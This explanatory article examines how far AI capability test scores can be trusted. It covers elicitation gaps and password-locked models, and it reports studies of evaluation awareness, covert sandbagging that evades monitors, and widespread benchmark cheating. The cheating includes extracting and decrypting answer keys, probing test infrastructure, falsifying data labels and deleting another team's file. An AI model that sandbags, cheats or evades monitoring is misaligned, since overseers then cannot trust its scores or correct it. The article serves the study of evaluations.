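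The choice of tests might sometimes make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's short tasks come from a different collection than most of its longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement will seem to speed up once models reach them. Epoch AI's index could have a similar problem. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multistep reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared that year. The accelerations that both measures showed in 2024 may therefore share a cause other than faster progress, and their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it would be if the tests were unrelated.

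Even a perfect set of tests would produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated models whose abilities suddenly began improving twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

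## Why failing a test does not show that an ability is absent

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both rely on the results testers got from each model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the results testers got and those they could have got with better elicitation. If a model scores 20% on a hacking test and would have scored 60% with a better setup, the gap is 40 points, but the tester sees only the 20%.

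The results that testers "could have obtained" depend on how much effort we assume they make. In its guidelines, METR (2024) aims to measure the ability that someone could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model, and users of a released model will try many approaches that its testers didn't.

### A score as a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if a model finds and exploits a software flaw, it can do at least that much. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, provided the model did not memorise the answer, exploit a flaw in the scoring or make a lucky guess.

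Failing a test is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than passing it, because a failure can have many causes. A model that has the ability may still fail because it ran out of tokens, refused, misread the required format or lacked a tool.

A model's capability equals its score plus the gap, which is never negative. Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks in a test, and its developer would consider it dangerous if it could complete 50%. The developer can rule out danger only by showing that the gap is smaller than 40 points. Without any limit on the gap, the score is compatible with any capability from 10% to 100%.

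Critics therefore object that a test score can't rule out an ability, because it sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. Although a high score can justify adding safeguards, developers can't use a low score to justify leaving them out unless they can also show that the model's true ability is not much higher. The logic is hard to dispute, and arguments for a model's safety often rest on low scores. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how far scores usually fall below true ability.

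### How much each method adds

The easiest way to raise a score is a better prompt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried a simple one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. After each answer, an automated message confirmed only that the answer had been saved and invited the model to refine it or try a different approach. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 12.7 on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro.

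Some of that gain came from extra guesses, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept a correct answer once they had found it, so the gain would also show up in their final answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Testers can also put worked examples in the prompt. METR (2024) gave the base version of GPT-4 a demonstration of how an agent should behave, and the model completed 5% of a set of agent tasks. The version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 completed 30% with the same simple tools. The demonstration did not make up for the missing post-training, although METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. Examples also make failures on parts of a task harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that narrowly fails every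 part might learn the missing skills from material it reads while working.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it take actions and see the results. In February, METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, and found that the products didn't help. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that the products are designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though the test had no user to respond.

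Two other methods use more computing power at test time. A tester can let one attempt run for longer or make several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tried both on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Token budget, usual and raised | Gain from the raised budget (points) | Further gain from splitting it into ten attempts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
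| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

When one method fails to improve a model's results, other methods may still improve them. On HealthBench, longer attempts did not help, but ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, where an answer counted as a success if it beat the median score. A tester who tried only longer attempts might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

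Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the right answer, but the gain can be large when answers are easy to check. In a July post, METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Newer models tend to gain less from repeated attempts, and a few did slightly worse on FrontierMath when researchers split their budget across separate attempts.

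Longer attempts matter most in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, adding about 5.4 points each time, so another doubling would bring the model to about 35%. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost around $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

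A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI measures a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The upward trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so a tester with a small budget would have underestimated both the models and their rate of improvement.

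These results don't apply to every kind of work. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its horizon barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. But on a test of defending computer systems, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

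Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by changing the model itself. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on synthetic records of agents working through hacking puzzles. The model's first-attempt success rate on a standard set of puzzles rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. A second attempt added 1.0 percentage point for the original model and 1.9 for the trained one, so the gains from different methods can build on each other. Some of the improvement may be new skill rather than existing ability, but the difference doesn't matter to a developer worried about what a thief could do with the model.

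### No success in thirty attempts

Even with the best possible setup, a tester who sees only failures may have been unlucky. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

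After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. At $10 a run, that would cost roughly $3,000 or $30,000 for a single task. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task under each set of conditions, which is reasonable for comparing averages over many tasks. But if all five attempts at one task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

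The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the 30 attempts are five at each of six tasks, and the model nearly always gets the same result each time it tries a given task, the tester has closer to six observations than 30. The upper limit for the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 39%.

More importantly, the limit holds only for the setup that the tester used. Repeating a test reduces the error from chance but not the elicitation gap. For example, AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who ran it 1,000 times with 10 million tokens would have seen 1,000 failures and calculated an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit would have been correct for 10 million tokens, but it couldn't have been used to estimate how often a model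 would succeed with 50 million.

CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* makes a similar point about lying. If a model doesn't lie in any of 100 tests, the tester knows only that it didn't lie in those 100 situations. The formula would put the upper limit on its rate of lying at 3%, but only for situations drawn from the same pool as the tests, and users will create situations outside that pool.

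### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers can't normally measure an elicitation gap because they don't know what the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could calculate how much of the ability they had recovered.

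In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The method worked less well when the training examples came from a weaker model. The locked models then outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level, no matter how many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened a real safety test, in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Training on subjects outside the lock wasn't very effective either.

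Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers, but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability when the locked model already succeeded fairly often. On hard mathematics problems, the locked model was imitating a very weak model and almost never produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward.

Later studies mostly confirm this picture. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on one correct demonstration from the test itself restored full performance in every password-locked model. Prompting was unreliable, and training on other tasks failed. The researchers warn that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms for its own reasons.

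Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models without any training. They compared each model's internal activity when it answered well and when it answered badly, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to the value it had when the model answered well. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the activity had moved roughly halfway to that value, and then rose steeply. Someone who had moved it only a third of the way would have seen no improvement and could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

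This method is limited because it needs a sample of the model answering well. Le and colleagues obtained one from the locked models by using the password, but as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, a tester who knows the password has no need for elicitation. That paper's method gets a substitute sample by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, which recovers part of the ability. Le and colleagues' method also failed completely on models with an extra kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity afresh at every step.

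### Gains found after release

Releasing a model helps show how much earlier tests missed. The model stays the same while thousands of people look for better ways to use it, so any better results they get were possible from the start. According to CFG, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that "you have to deploy [a model] to a million people" to discover some of what it can do.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then built a better scaffold for the same model, and with it the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had allowed for an elicitation gap of 50 points, which would have seemed very cautious, would still have underestimated the model.

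This case probably isn't typical. People rarely publish scaffolds that don't work, so the known examples exaggerate the usual gain. But published gains may also understate the gap between a particular model's test results and its abilities, because most users can't freely fine-tune a closed model, and they lose interest when a newer one comes out. Falling prices can also widen access to an ability even if nobody finds a better method. An attack that needs a billion tokens may be too expensive in the year of a model's release but affordable two years later.

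Eli and Joel compare such improvements in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a new scaffold raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. A developer could use past gains to set a safety margin, but a single number can leave out large differences between tasks. Naptime's gain on buffer overflows is weak evidence of how much a scaffold would help with biology.

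### Whether a developer can close the gap

Large gains like Naptime's may mostly reflect weak first attempts. Developers have more staff, more computing power and fuller access to the model than outside testers do. Some people argue that when a well-resourced developer fine-tunes a model, this closes most of the gap between its measured and actual ability.

METR's 2024 experiment is good evidence for this view. OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex failed to beat METR's own scaffolds, which also supports this view.

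But METR's tasks were fairly easy and mostly unrelated to dangerous abilities, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. Each success rate also had a margin of error of 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates what people could get a model to do from what the model might do unprompted. To judge the first, a developer can compare its testers' resources with those of people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, is probably better at drawing out a model's abilities than any lone terrorist. This comparison holds only while the model is secure on the developer's servers, as no team can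 match everyone who might download an open model. The developer also has to repeat the tests as methods improve.

When the concern is what a model might do unprompted, the developer has to show that fine-tuning would penalise any underperformance. This is difficult if the model can outperform the people who write the demonstrations. The model may also work differently from them. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might stop using a strategy that suits it.

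Several kinds of evidence would support a developer's claim to have closed most of the gap between a model's test score and its actual ability. One is an analysis of the model's failures. Under METR's guidelines, testers should read every failed run and sort the causes. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, and testers should fix these or count them as successes. Others have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. If a third party confirms that only failures of this second kind remain, a low score is much stronger evidence that the ability is absent.

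The developer should also show that the score has stopped rising with more tokens, attempts and training examples, and that a second team has tried and failed to beat the result. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, since a team that can't recover an ability known to be there has little basis for declaring another one absent. When METR published these guidelines, it described them as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them.

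The most convincing evidence would be a record of predictions. Before each release, the developer would state how far it expected anyone to be able to raise the model's score, then later compare that with what users achieved. Even a perfect record would take a long time to become strong evidence. If ten models in a row stayed within the predicted margin, the chance of the next one exceeding it could still be as high as 26%, by the formula for repeated failures. That figure also assumes the next model is much like the previous ten.

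## Models that recognise tests, cheat or underperform

The elicitation gap comes mostly from testers' choices, such as a small token budget or a weak scaffold, but a model's own behaviour can also distort its score. Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms on a test, lowers the score. Reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring or breaks the rules of the task, raises it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It affects the score only if the model acts on it, which could raise or lower the score.

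Reward hacking doesn't require evaluation awareness. A model can write code that passes a customer's checks without doing what the customer wanted, and it may do the same in a test without knowing it is being tested. Sandbagging usually does require awareness, because a model that couldn't recognise tests would have to underperform for its users too.

Deliberate underperformance on tests is hard to correct for because the error can grow with the capability being measured. Most measurement errors are manageable because they don't depend on the thing being measured, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos low. In an invented example, two models deliberately score 30% on any test they recognise. The weaker model could score 40% and recognises one test in ten, so it averages 39%. The stronger model could score 80% but recognises nine in ten, so it averages 35% and looks weaker. A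 correction worked out from the first model's results would be useless for the second. Newer and stronger models do seem to be better at recognising tests.

### Recognising a test

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's best results as 0.83 for all transcripts and 0.95 for those of agents at work. These figures are the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

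Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers now use before releasing a model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored the same company's older ones.

How often a model classes transcripts as tests depends heavily on the wording of the question. On transcripts from a coding benchmark and a benchmark of professional work, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% when asked where the conversation came from. A low result may therefore mean only that the researchers asked the wrong question. Both studies also asked directly, so they show what a model can recognise when prompted, but not how often it considers the matter unprompted. They also assume that the model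 answers honestly.

Even a model that matched the best of these results could mistake many real conversations for tests. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to a result of about 0.88, and that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Only about 0.4% of the conversations it flags would be tests. If it underperformed whenever it suspected a test, it would do so in a fifth of real conversations, and its developer would surely notice. Underperformance on dangerous abilities would be harder to notice, because few ordinary users ask for help with, for example, growing a virus. A model could do badly on the whole subject without many people finding out.

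Developers and outside evaluators also look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested when nobody has asked it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that because Astra showed this awareness so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

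More realistic tests seem to produce less of this reasoning. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%, so the awareness the models expressed does not explain why Astra behaved better.

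Awareness of being tested is harder to rule out when a model doesn't put it into words. Anthropic looked for such awareness in Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests contained internal signs of it. Of the individual turns, 6.5% showed internal signs only, 0.3% showed both internal and written signs, 0.8% showed written signs only, and 9.4% were unclear. Fewer than one in twenty of the turns with clear internal signs also had a written one, so a developer who read only the model's output would have missed nearly all of them.

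Internal signs that a model recognises a test might not affect its behaviour. Researchers can check this by strengthening or suppressing the internal signal and seeing whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Anthropic, in which this changed behaviour relevant to safety. Awareness of being tested therefore partly determines how a model behaves in such tests, but suppressing the signal might not change a score in mathematics or programming.

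Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a study of training in coding environments with a high risk of cheating. In about 24% of episodes, the model's internal activity showed awareness of grading, almost always without any written sign. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but it didn't affect the code.

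### Underperforming on purpose

Nearly all the evidence about sandbagging comes from models that researchers told or trained to sandbag. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model then checked the written reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor still caught Sol nearly every time, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, and none of them on a set of software tasks. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees a model's actions, caught almost none of the sandbagging on WMDP by either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". METR also relied on an automated review of written reasoning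 when it looked for underperformance in GPT-5. That was a reasonable check for a model that couldn't control its reasoning well, but a similar check on Astra would be much weaker evidence.

A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether it is deliberate or an honest mistake. Refusals are much easier to handle because the developer can see them. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. Many of the lost points came from refusals and deliberately incomplete answers. OpenAI counted all of these as correct to get a cautious upper estimate of 90.0%. A developer can't make this adjustment for covert sandbagging because it can't tell which wrong answers were deliberate.

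AISI ran an exercise to test whether investigators could detect sandbagging without knowing in advance which models were doing it. In the game, described by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared the models and a blue team had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. The blue team did not win. Several methods that examine or disturb a model's internal activity later showed promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the methods would have let the blue team win. They also could not estimate a detection rate, because the exercise had only ten models and one blue team.

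The results from password-locked models suggest that recovering a hidden ability may be easier than detecting that a model has one. A developer could fine-tune all its models on correct demonstrations before testing them, without first deciding which ones to suspect. But such demonstrations are scarce for the hardest and most dangerous tasks.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag without instructions. One of Apollo's tests for GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close to showing this. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, and Astra falsified nothing. The models were evidently able to do the task properly but sometimes submitted false work. However, falsifying research data differs from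 hiding an ability in a capability test. AISI also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found none.

Such results are reassuring only to the extent that testers would have noticed sandbagging. METR (2026) discusses a related problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often and fairly openly. METR found this partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR might be more worried if a later model showed far fewer such problems, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

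### Cheating and the time horizon

Sol's cheating also made its time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

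| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Sol would have succeeded without cheating |

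The first row uses METR's usual method. None of the assumptions is likely to be exactly right, because a model may cheat both on tasks it could have done honestly and on tasks it could not. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model at this level, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

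Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, rather than on its own test, which could not settle the question.

The scoring rule mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to the news site gentic.news, METR estimated its horizon at 5.7 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and 13 hours when they counted as successes. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with about 24 for Sol. Two models don't establish a trend, but there is reason to expect one. As a model improves, its horizon depends on fewer and longer tasks, so cheating on a handful of them can change the estimate more.

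### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the test. How often a model tried to cheat had no clear relationship with its capability, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on how each developer trains its models.

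In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI notes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and knows of no case in which cheating has inflated a published score. Manual review is probably the best safeguard available, but it slows testing, and reviewers can miss cheating that looks like ordinary work.

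Without such a review, the error can be large. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Of two earlier audits, one found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. The first figure includes failed runs, so only the second is directly comparable with the new result. It is about eleven times lower.

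Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to. That could easily be chance, because the 1,518 runs work out at only one attempt per model at each task under each of three prompts. The averages across all 22 models are more reliable.

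Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted can also make agents more likely to cheat. In 17 experiments with six frontier models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

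When a developer tests a team of agents, one agent's discovery of a loophole can spoil the whole team's results. The developer therefore can't treat the agents' results as independent, and a cheating rate measured on single agents may greatly underestimate cheating in the group.

The widest public comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the test had results for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude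 Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Cheating can raise a model's success rate by no more than the share of tasks on which it cheats. It could have added at most 0.8 percentage points to GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, but up to 62.8 points to Gemini 3.8 Flash's. If an ordinary benchmark had similar loopholes, a comparison between two such models could depend more on how often they cheat than on their skill.

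Gray Swan's figures can't be used to correct other benchmarks, though, because its scenarios also cover misconduct that would not raise a test score. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate of misconduct could also mean either that the model is honest or that it recognised the test and behaved better than it would at work.

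### Whether the errors are small enough to ignore

Some measured effects on capability scores are tiny. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,266 web-research problems, the model worked out on two of them that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answer key. It used 40.5 million tokens on one of these problems. On nine others, it came across leaked answers in public sources, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. Together, these eleven problems make up less than 1% of the benchmark.

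There is also good reason to expect test recognition to distort tests of capability less than tests of good behaviour. A model that recognises a test of its honesty can pass by behaving well until the test is over, but recognising a hard mathematics test isn't enough to pass it. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for completing tasks, so a model that habitually did badly would receive less reward during training. This argument fits the finding that awareness of grading changed the presentation of code but not the code itself.

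The argument is fairly convincing for sandbagging on ordinary tasks. It is weaker for dangerous tasks, because developers train models to refuse many of them, so training does not always reward doing them well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as already a significant challenge for tests of how models tend to behave, and warns that capable models may also moderate their performance in other tests. There is little evidence so far that models have done this on a scale that would change a capability score.

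Training that rewards high scores discourages underperformance, but it also encourages reward hacking, because it rewards any method that gets a high score. The 15-point difference that Kouremetis found and the spread in METR's estimates for Sol are both too large to ignore.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error, but the way cheating is scored can have the opposite effect. METR usually counts every detected cheat as a failure, even on tasks the model could have done honestly, so the final figure may be too low. In cybersecurity, the cheating may itself demonstrate the ability being tested. A model that breaks into the system holding the answers has shown that it can break into a system, even though it failed the task as set.

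A developer can narrow the range by closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again. If the model succeeds without cheating, the original failure came from the scoring rule, not a lack of ability. If it fails, the developer has better evidence that it cannot do the task. But the model may find another loophole, as some did in Kouremetis's experiment, and each extra round takes time to run and review.

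## Whether test results match ability in real work

A model can score well on a sound test without cheating and still disappoint the people who use it. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts results outside the test. A company could measure it by testing several models, giving each one real jobs, and checking whether the models with higher scores did better. The answer depends on which outcome the company cares about. A coding benchmark might predict how many bugs a model will fix but not how much time it will save the programmers who work with it.

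A test can also rank models correctly and still mislead people about how much work the models will complete. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, then complete 10%, 15% and 20% of a company's jobs. The scores correlate perfectly with the results, but anyone who read them as completion rates would expect four times as much finished work as the company got.

Studies of real work have tested whether a model can do a task alone, whether its output is good enough to use, and whether it makes people faster or more capable. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that finishes only a third of a programmer's tasks could still save a lot of time if its failures are obvious, while one that usually writes correct code could save none if checking it takes hours.

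### Whether AI makes programmers faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

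Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so their benchmark scores did not suggest that these developers would slow down.

The models in that trial are long out of date, and the developers knew their projects so well that they may have had unusually little to gain from using AI. The more lasting result is that they misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, because many later estimates of AI's usefulness depend on what people say about their own work.

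METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It brought back 10 of the original developers, recruited 47 others, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. AI cut the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

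The trial had become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withheld those two tasks, the trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

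METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them. Assigning tasks would prevent developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but the results would be weaker evidence about their normal work.

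### Whether working code is good enough to use

Automatic tests check whether code behaves correctly, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. To measure the difference, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pieces of code by five AI models and decide whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

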